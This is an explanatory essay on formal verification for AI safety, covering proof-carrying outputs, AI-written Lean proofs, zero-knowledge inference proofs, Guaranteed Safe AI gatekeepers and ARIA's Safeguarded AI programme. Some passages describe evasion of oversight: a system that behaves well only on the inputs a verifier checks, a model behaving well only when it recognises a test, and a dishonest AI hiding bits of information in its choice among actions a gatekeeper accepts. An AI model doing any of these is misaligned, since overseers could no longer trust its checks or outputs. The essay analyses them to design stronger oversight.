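Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to whether a self-modifying system stays safe after a modification. If the rule for self-modification makes at least one safe system unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next modification will keep it safe. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can be given lasting certification.

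That conclusion does not follow for individual systems. Suppose a program gives the same number in answer to every question, and each modification adds 1 to that number. A program is safe if it always answers and never answers 1,000. A program that answers 999 is safe now but unsafe after one modification, so the theorem applies to this rule for self-modification. But a program that starts at 1,001 will answer 1,002, then 1,003, and so on, so it is provably safe forever even though it never stops changing.

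The paper also proves a theorem about verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve it if all of that behaviour is correct. For any such verifier, there is a changing system that passes every check but always misbehaves on some other input. The proof builds a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will examine. This is a good argument against relying on a predictable test. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and asserts that every verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. The proofs of claim A are counterexamples, since they use the network's weights to cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines.

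His argument against using one AI to supervise another has a similar weakness. He assumes that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must also modify itself, so the supervisor would need a supervisor too. But a small, fixed program can check a proof written by a much more capable system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and objects that the AI would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That would make the AI less useful, perhaps much less, but it would not make supervision impossible. He also acknowledges that his theorems cannot determine whether a particular deployed system will ever fail, which he calls "an empirical question".

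## Proofs about a model's outputs

A small program can check a proof written by a much more capable system, so people can require a proof with each output instead of proving something about the model itself. For example, a user asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 6 and gives two integer multipliers, −1 and 3. The user checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so it cannot be larger than 6. This confirms the answer, and the user doesn't need to know anything about the model. If the model had answered 3, no integer multipliers would have worked, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

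### Having the model write a program

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes not deploying the most powerful neural networks. People would use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms as ordinary software, then run only the software. In the method, which Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes a specification, an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program checks the proof. The talk builds on *Provably safe systems*, which Tegmark wrote with Steve Omohundro.

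The case for this approach rests on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark puts the checker at about 300 lines of Python, however long the program and its proof are. Users can therefore rely on a checked proof even if the AI that wrote it is far more capable than they are, or dishonest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that a hallucinated proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. A program can also be much easier to verify than a network that does the same task, because its author can choose a structure that keeps the proof simple. One proof covers every later run of the program, whereas verifying the model's answer about 84 and 30 doesn't verify its answer about the next pair of numbers.

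In tests by Tegmark's group, AI systems wrote both a program and its proof for 82% of specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people supplied the program, the AI proved it correct 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier. These figures predate the work on software libraries described below. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a similar proposal for programming assistants, in which the company's server sends each piece of code with a proof of some safety property and the user's computer checks the proof.

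A dishonest author can still exploit a weak specification. Suppose a program should return the larger of two positive numbers, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as both. A program that returns their sum meets this specification. Also requiring the result to equal one of the inputs rules out the sum, but still allows a program that returns the right number and sends both inputs to a stranger. People rarely write such requirements down because a careful human programmer would do neither of these things, but they have to if the proof is meant to replace trust in the author.

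Some of what networks learn may also be impossible to write as verified code. Tegmark conjectures that the share that can be extracted as code grows with a network's intelligence. This is plausible for steering a rocket, where engineers can state the goal in equations. But even better code for recognising a dog could not be proved correct, because there is still no definition of the right answer.

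### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

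The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a library on many generated inputs and checks for crashes, using a small program, the entry point, that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. While a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, a typical proof in the project covers every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10^150,000,000. It establishes that the program exits normally, with no crash, failed assertion or memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory it was given. Using existing tests reduced the risk that Claude would choose claims that were easy to prove.

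Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers only the repaired code.

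Each proof is also about a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and servers use other processors, so they run a different compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof of this kind to cover a whole program on the x86 processors common in PCs. Like Claude's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it.

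A decompression library that never crashes can still return the wrong file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Ruling them out requires a specification of what the software should do, such as the published standard for the data format used by zlib, a compression library. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows this standard.

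Even then, the proof covers only the software it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing another implementation of zlib, this one verified in the proof assistant Lean. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, which the proof assumed to be correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the program's surroundings.

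### AI-written mathematics checked in Lean

Mathematics is the clearest case where a proof can be trusted without trusting its author, because a theorem doesn't require modeling a processor or an operating system. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

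To rely on Claude's proof, a mathematician has to confirm that Lean accepts it, that the final statement is Fermat's, and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. The last check is needed because a Lean file can declare anything as an axiom, including the theorem it is meant to prove. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Anthropic reports that this proof uses only the three standard ones and that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

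In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and that six checkers accepted it. No one has read the whole proof or can yet explain why it works.

Errors are more likely in the statement than in the proof. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 Lean files that OpenAI published with its AI-written papers proved something other than the theorem the paper claimed, though Lean had checked the proofs correctly. A reader can compare the formal and informal statements of Fermat's theorem in a minute, but the comparison takes much longer when a theorem relies on pages of new definitions.

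Lean has had bugs as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, for which Lean displayed its usual check marks. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel's rules of logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Running a proof through several separately written checkers, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, protects against most faults of this kind.

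### Self-proving models

In 2024 Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training "self-proving" models, which prove to a fixed checking program that each of their answers is correct. The idea comes from interactive proofs, developed in the 1980s. In these proofs, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker checker tests it by sending the prover random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim.

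A randomized check can take far less computation than repeating the work. Suppose a prover has multiplied two matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that accounts for most of the computation in running a neural network. Matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last number is 51. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, say (1, 1). Multiplying B by this column gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that result gives (41, 93). Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 1) gives (41, 94). The results differ, so the checker rejects the claim.

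The column (1, 0) would have missed the error, since both calculations give (19, 43). In general, a wrong product passes for at most half of the possible columns, so the probability that it passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a round takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion. The prover has to commit to a product before it sees the column, because otherwise it could choose an error that the column misses.

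*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives the general definition. A proof system is sound with error δ if, for every false claim and every prover, however powerful,

Pr(checker accepts) ≤ δ.

The probability here is only over the checker's own random choices, whereas accuracy is an average over questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that self-proving models combine the two. Soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the checker is an average over some distribution of inputs.

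Suppose two models each find the right greatest common divisor for 95% of questions, and one of them, a self-proving model, also supplies valid multipliers whenever it is right. Out of 1,000 questions, the ordinary model gives about 50 wrong answers, and the user cannot tell which they are. The self-proving model also fails on about 50, but the checker rejects all of them. If people start asking harder questions, both models may get worse, but the checker will still accept no wrong answers. Even an attacker who searches for the worst possible question can only make the model fail to produce an accepted answer. Soundness therefore holds even when the questions in use differ from those in testing, a change that invalidates a binomial interval.

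A proof about a model's output needs a checker, which someone has to write first. *How to Avoid Debate* proposes proof systems for computations with a defined result, in which an honest prover does only moderate extra work and the checker's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on a handcrafted checker, and trains a neural network as the checker instead. This widens the range of tasks, but the trained checker can be wrong, and its soundness has to be measured instead of proved.

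### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

People who use a model over the internet cannot see which model answered, so the provider might run a smaller one to save money. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's weights.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) has the provider publish a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. The system then proves each transformer block separately, with fingerprints of the values that enter and leave it. The fingerprint at the end of one block must match the one at the start of the next. A provider who replaced the fifth block with a version that needs less compute would have to prove a false statement about that block or find two sets of values with the same fingerprint. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts the chance of such a provider succeeding at about 3 × 10^−37, under standard cryptographic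 assumptions.

These times are for a machine without a graphics card, except in the last row, which is a projection for a machine with one. The width is the number of values that represent each token.

| Width | Proving the attention layer | Proving a whole block | Checking the attention proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 64 | 22 seconds | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
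| 128 | 93 seconds | 94 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 256 | 184 seconds | Out of memory | 3.4 seconds |
| 768 (smallest GPT-2) | About 25 seconds | About 68 seconds | Not measured |

At the projected speed, proving the 12 blocks of the smallest GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes one after another, or about two minutes on 12 graphics processors. The proof would be only roughly 83 kilobytes. Wang suggests the method for audits and for medical or legal decisions that can wait several minutes, but rules it out for live conversation.

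The proof establishes only that the committed model produced the output, so a harmful response gets just as valid a proof as a harmless one. Wang also explicitly excludes attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data. But if auditors have tested or verified certain weights, users can use the proof to confirm that the service is running those weights. The computation being proved differs slightly from the original network, because NanoZK replaces functions such as the softmax with tables of 65,536 entries. The effect on the model's predictions was too small to measure, but a strict theorem about the original network would have to allow for it.

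This kind of soundness is also weaker than the soundness in the matrix example, where no amount of computing power helps a dishonest prover. NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that today's computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, and Wang acknowledges that a quantum computer could break it.

### Certificates for parts of a pipeline

Many products combine a language model with software that searches for documents, scores the answer or carries out actions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) draws a trust boundary within such a system. The language model and anything else that interprets text are outside the boundary and remain unproved. Once their results have a definite structure, such as a list of claims or a proposed action, Lean checks the calculations that follow.

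One certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. Suppose a medical answer contains 20 equally important claims. One claim says the drug suits a patient with poor kidneys, but the drug's label contradicts it. A system that counts only supported claims would report 95% support and release the answer. The certificate also measures the share of contradicted claims, here 5%, and blocks the answer if that share exceeds a limit of, say, 2%. But a trained model decides whether the label contradicts the claim. If the model wrongly classifies the claim as supported, Lean will certify, correctly given that input, that 0% of the answer is contradicted, and the patient may get the wrong drug. Koomullil names five such unproved assumptions, including that the system correctly judges whether a document supports a claim and correctly divides an answer into claims.

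In a test on questions about encyclopedia articles, the certificate caught every contradiction Koomullil planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. In another test, Lean checked that each action by an agent working with files met stated conditions before the agent took it. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil injected, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands, but fell short of the 95% target. Every proof was valid, but some unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not cover what made them unsafe.

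### Tasks without a checkable output

Proofs of outputs work best where somebody can define in advance what counts as a right answer and recognise one from the output alone. This is true of theorems, programs with exact specifications, timetables, routes and counterexamples to claims about a network. Even so, while a timetable can be proved valid by checking it against every rule, there may be no short proof of a model's report that no valid timetable exists.

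Advice is harder to check because whether someone should leave a job, for example, depends on what they value and on events that have not happened yet. A checker can confirm that a recommended dose matches the label, but not that taking the drug is wise. Persuasion does harm through its effect on the reader, and a checker could verify every sentence in an article without detecting that it misleads by omission.

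Open-ended actions can be partly verified. A program can prove that an agent deletes files only in one folder or sends no e-mail without approval, but not that an e-mail is honest. A series of permitted steps may also have a combined effect that no rule covers. Koomullil does not intend the certificates for creative writing or open-ended generation, and recommends them only where a mistake costs about ten times as much as the check.

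Where such proofs are missing, developers often use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this method without claiming formal soundness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the judge's verdicts were little better than chance because it lacked the knowledge to recognise a flawed argument. The greatest common divisor example does not have this weakness, because checking an answer requires only multiplication and addition, even if the system that produced it has far more knowledge than the checker.

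## From a theorem about the network to a claim about the deployed system

A theorem about a network supports a claim about safety only in combination with other premises. Most harm happens outside the computer, so the evidence for those premises has to come from observation. By contrast, anyone can check a greatest common divisor without knowing anything about the world.

### The dispute over program proofs

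In 1979, long before anyone verified a neural network, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work. They argued that mistakes would survive in proofs of program correctness because such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would read them. They also pointed out that somebody has to translate informal requirements into a formal specification, and that no proof can show the translation is right. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, dismissed an early version of their paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

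Proof checkers have largely answered the complaint about unread proofs. No one has read all of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but six programs have checked it. The complaint about specifications still stands, since some Lean files contain correct proofs of something other than the intended theorem.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. A proof can establish what follows from the rules of a program as a mathematical object, but only observation can tell us whether a physical computer follows those rules. Arithmetic has the same limitation. 1 + 1 is certainly 2, but a litre of water and a litre of alcohol make only about 1.93 litres when mixed. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a running program's behaviour, even in theory. Ten computer scientists condemned his article in a joint letter. Defenders of verification replied that they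 had never claimed such certainty, and that a proof about a good model still rules out many faults.

These positions are compatible, but customers may take the word "proved" as a promise about the product. In the 1980s the UK Ministry of Defence developed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and promoted it as mathematically proved. Avra Cohn, who worked on the verification, warned in 1989 that the proof related one description of the chip to another and could not show that a manufactured chip matched either. Charter Technologies, which had a licence to sell VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, partly over the claims of proof. The company went into liquidation before a court ruled.

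### Premises that a proof cannot supply

To get from a theorem about a network to the claim that a system is safe to use, four other things have to be true:

- The specification rules out the harm that people want to avoid.
- The proved region contains the inputs that will occur.
- Any mathematical description of the surroundings is accurate enough.
- The system in use is the one that the theorem describes.

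Suppose an engineer estimates that these four premises have a 1%, 5%, 2% and 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false, leaving the conclusion unsupported, could then be as high as 9%, however rigorous the proof. A one-in-a-million chance of a bug in the verifier would add almost nothing to this total. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more from testing the premises than from improving the proof.

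The robot on the ridge shows how much a small error in describing the surroundings can matter. The proof that it never falls if it starts within 1 metre of the centre line assumes that the slope doubles the robot's distance from the centre every second. If the true factor is 2.1, a robot that starts at 0.95 metres moves to 0.995, 1.09, 1.29, 1.70 and then 2.58 metres over five seconds, and falls off the edge. The proof is correct for a factor of 2, but it doesn't apply to this slightly different ridge.

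Ladner and colleagues explain that some benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition already differ from the applications they represent. A learned database index, for example, uses a tree of networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle this switch badly, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead. The benchmark for an object detector replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. In a benchmark about electricity grids, the proof has to cover changes in demand that do not exactly obey physical laws. These simplifications are reasonable in a competition between verifiers, but a proof about a simplified network does not apply to the original.

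### Boxes around sentences

The competition's sentence classifiers come from a benchmark called safeNLP. Its designers motivate it by citing EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose, when asked, that they are not human, and the danger that medical chatbots will give harmful advice. The designers made variants of sentences by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. Each variant's embedding is a point with 30 coordinates, and each specification covers the smallest box around the embeddings of one sentence's variants.

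The box may miss real paraphrases. Suppose it surrounds 99 versions of a question. In any one coordinate, a new version from the same source is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it lies outside the range of the others 2% of the time. If the 30 coordinates were independent, it would fall inside the box 0.98^30, or 55%, of the time. Real coordinates are related, which can raise this figure. However they are related, the chance of falling outside a box around n versions is at most 30 × 2/(n + 1), so about 6,000 versions would keep it to about 1% or less. This only holds for new versions made in the same way, and real users may phrase the question differently.

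The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. It has more than a billion corners, so nearly all of them are empty when the box holds only 99 sentences. A proof can therefore fail because of an input that could never occur. It is worse if the box contains a sentence with a different meaning. If "Do you like robots?" falls inside the box for "Are you a robot?", a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label.

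The specifications are also one-sided because each requires the positive class throughout a box. A classifier that labelled every sentence positive would satisfy all 1,080 of them. Even a good classifier only recognises the question. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, in which another component writes the reply. Showing that the chatbot admits to being a machine requires separate evidence.

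A developer could test how well the verified boxes cover real use by collecting fresh questions from users and counting how many fall inside a box. If all 300 questions in a sample did, the 3/n rule would support the claim that less than 1% of questions fall outside every box, provided that later users resemble those in the sample. If only 180 did, the proofs would not cover the other 120, although the classifier might still classify them correctly.

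### Pictures from a generator

Proofs about systems that use cameras have a similar problem, since nobody can write down the set of all pictures a camera might take. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the controller is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures, and an image generator stands in for the camera. The generator makes each picture from four numbers, which are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, which is much easier to verify than a network that takes every pixel as an input.

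A proof covers every picture the generator can make within these ranges. It does not cover a wet surface, a long shadow or a parked truck unless the two extra numbers happen to capture it. To extend the proof to real pictures, somebody would have to show that each one is close to a generated picture for the same position and heading. Suppose the difference is never more than 2 units on some scale, and the controller's output changes by at most 0.1 per unit. Widening the proved output limits by 0.2 would then cover the real pictures too. A verifier could prove the 0.1 figure because it is a property of the network, but the 2-unit figure depends on cameras and weather, so only photographs can support it.

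The proved property is also not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. For position and heading x, and for any permitted values of the other two inputs, the benchmark requires

A·x + b + L ≤ controller's output ≤ A·x + b + U,

where A·x + b is a simple linear formula and L and U are the permitted errors. The idea is to use the formula in place of the controller when calculating the aircraft's path. A controller that steered straight off the taxiway could match its formula perfectly. A claim about the aircraft needs a second proof that combines the formula and its errors with equations of motion, and those equations have to suit the real aircraft, including its tyres and the wind.

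### Guaranteed Safe AI

One response is to include the surroundings in the theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, calls for AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. One form of the guarantee is

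for every model m in a set M, the probability under m of violating the specification is at most ε.

The probabilities within each model account for chance, such as gusts of wind, while the set M accounts for facts that nobody can assign a probability to. The paper also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimated limit on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate with more computation. It requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

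The argument for this approach starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Deploying a system can also change the conditions it operates in, for instance if people drive more aggressively around self-driving cars. And testing cannot rule out that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers achieved this reduction with estimates and safety margins rather than proofs about the world.

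Supporters often describe a system in which an untrusted AI proposes an action, such as a schedule for power stations, and gives a gatekeeper a proof that the action is acceptable in the world model. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. A dishonest AI could still exploit its choice among acceptable actions. If 1,024 schedules would pass, each choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Some supporters therefore want a further proof that the proposed answer is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse.

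### Objections and replies

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, values verification as one method among several but thinks many papers overclaim. He objects that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat its rounded numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. He is right about size, since the largest complete language model in the verification work described earlier has 124 million parameters, and those results covered only tiny disturbances. But a gatekeeper verifies what the model proposes, so it does not need a theorem about the model's weights.

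His objection to world models is harder to answer. Someone who proves a system safe in a world model still has to show that the model matches reality, so he thinks the proof leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". He would rather work directly on what could go wrong and why. Other critics cite the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software engineers verified against internal bugs, but by one analysis software causes only about 20% of the risk on Mars missions.

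Supporters reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, which can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. The same idea repairs the proof about the robot. Suppose the slope multiplies the robot's distance by a factor that may change every second but is always between 1.9 and 2.1. A robot that starts within 0.9 metres of the centre line then always stays within 0.9 metres, because its next position is at most 2.1 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.89. Allowing for this variation reduces the safe region from 1 metre to 0.9 metres.

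Somebody still has to justify the range from 1.9 to 2.1, and ice on the ridge might take the factor outside it. Supporters therefore add monitoring. From 0.8 metres, the model predicts a next position between 0.52 and 0.68. If the robot reaches 0.75, the model is wrong and a more cautious backup controller should take over. Critics reply that a true guarantee would make monitoring pointless, and they have a point about the word "guaranteed". Combining the proof with monitoring is still sensible engineering, but it works only if the monitor detects the error in time and the backup is safe under conditions that the world model did not include.

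The sharpest disagreement is about biology. *Provably safe systems* proposed that machines for making DNA should operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics note that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and that nobody could measure the starting state of a whole body in enough detail to simulate it.

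Supporters respond by proposing different claims to prove. A safety board could list permitted sequences, and engineers would then prove only that the machine cannot make any others. This is far more realistic, but the proof would not show that the listed sequences are harmless, which remains a biological judgement. Another proposal is to prove that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This would not require simulating a body or having exact starting data, but it would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and its supporters accept that it is beyond current capabilities.

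Critics also doubted in 2024 that AI would help soon enough. They expected it to help with writing proofs, but saw little sign that it could build accurate models of physics or biology. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as the work on 123 software libraries showed. There is still much less evidence that it can build accurate world models. Supporters want AI assistants to draft these models and look for surprising consequences. Human experts would review the results, so they would be responsible for noticing what the models omit.

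Both sides agree on some limits. At least one prominent supporter considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Electricity grids and supply chains are better candidates, because the science is mature and the effects of individual people average out. Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers will still have to deal with the risks of unverified systems. He also considers the distinction between tools and agents unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out. A gatekeeper could check each action, but only if the user has to go through it, and the mathematics does not prevent someone from running a model without one.

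### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme, first directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI in physical systems under mathematical guarantees and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come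 in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists the programme's budget as £59 million as of December 2026. ARIA dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications, though existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

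ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to its critics. Even so, the programme has moved towards problems where an accurate world model is easiest to build, because software interacts mostly with other software and with hardware that people designed. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools improve. She also treats as open the critics' question of how an outsider can know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question". Possible answers include zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware, which could show that a proof applies to a particular set of weights or a particular machine, but not that the proven property prevents the harm people are concerned about.

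### What safety standards accept

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to accept formal verification as part of the evidence for a system that contains a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, published a joint report on it in 2023, using the example of a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins also contributed a similar benchmark to the verification competition, hoping to give researchers a realistic example from aviation.

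The benchmark has three types of property. Robustness requires the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity requires it to move in the expected direction, so that signs of greater wear do not lengthen the predicted life. The third type requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. A network that always predicted 500 hours would satisfy robustness everywhere, and monotonicity too if the specification allows the estimate to stay the same. The range properties could expose such a network, but checking whether its estimates are accurate requires maintenance records. EASA first issued its guidance on machine learning as concept papers, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

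CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for industrial control tasks such as regulating cooling towers and steering particle beams. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), Fink, Adiego and colleagues found that few standards deal with machine learning in safety-critical systems.

| Document | Scope | Type | Position on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
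| IEC 61511 | Safety systems in the process industry | International standard | Does not consider them for safety systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Series; the part on formal methods dates from 2023 | Recommends formal methods for high-risk systems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Recommends formal methods for high-risk systems |
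| ISO/IEC 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Technical report, 2024 | Recommends formal methods for high-risk systems |

The documents differ in authority. A publicly available specification is provisional, and ISO must later confirm it, turn it into a full standard or withdraw it. A technical report provides information and sets no requirements. A recommendation to use formal methods does not mean that a theorem is sufficient evidence on its own. IEC 61511, which applies to chemical plants, has no provision for using a neural network as a safety system, even if a developer has proved a property of that network.

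According to Fink and colleagues, the three newer documents recommend dividing specification work among people with different expertise. A safety engineer uses a risk analysis to identify what must not happen. A control engineer turns this into a concrete requirement, such as keeping a temperature below 60°C. A formal methods specialist then translates the requirement into logic that a verifier can read. The three experts often have to repeat the process because they use different terms and expect different things from a specification.

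An earlier CERN study of a cooling tower illustrates the translation. The engineers wanted to know whether the controller could ever select a fan speed within a certain range. They gave the verifier the opposite claim, that the speed is always outside the range, so a counterexample is an input for which the controller selects a speed within it. Showing that the controller does this when the water is hot would need another specification.

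In the workflow of Fink and colleagues, engineers go back and revise the network or the requirement if verification fails. If it succeeds, they deploy the controller and monitor it to check whether the plant still behaves as the proof assumed.
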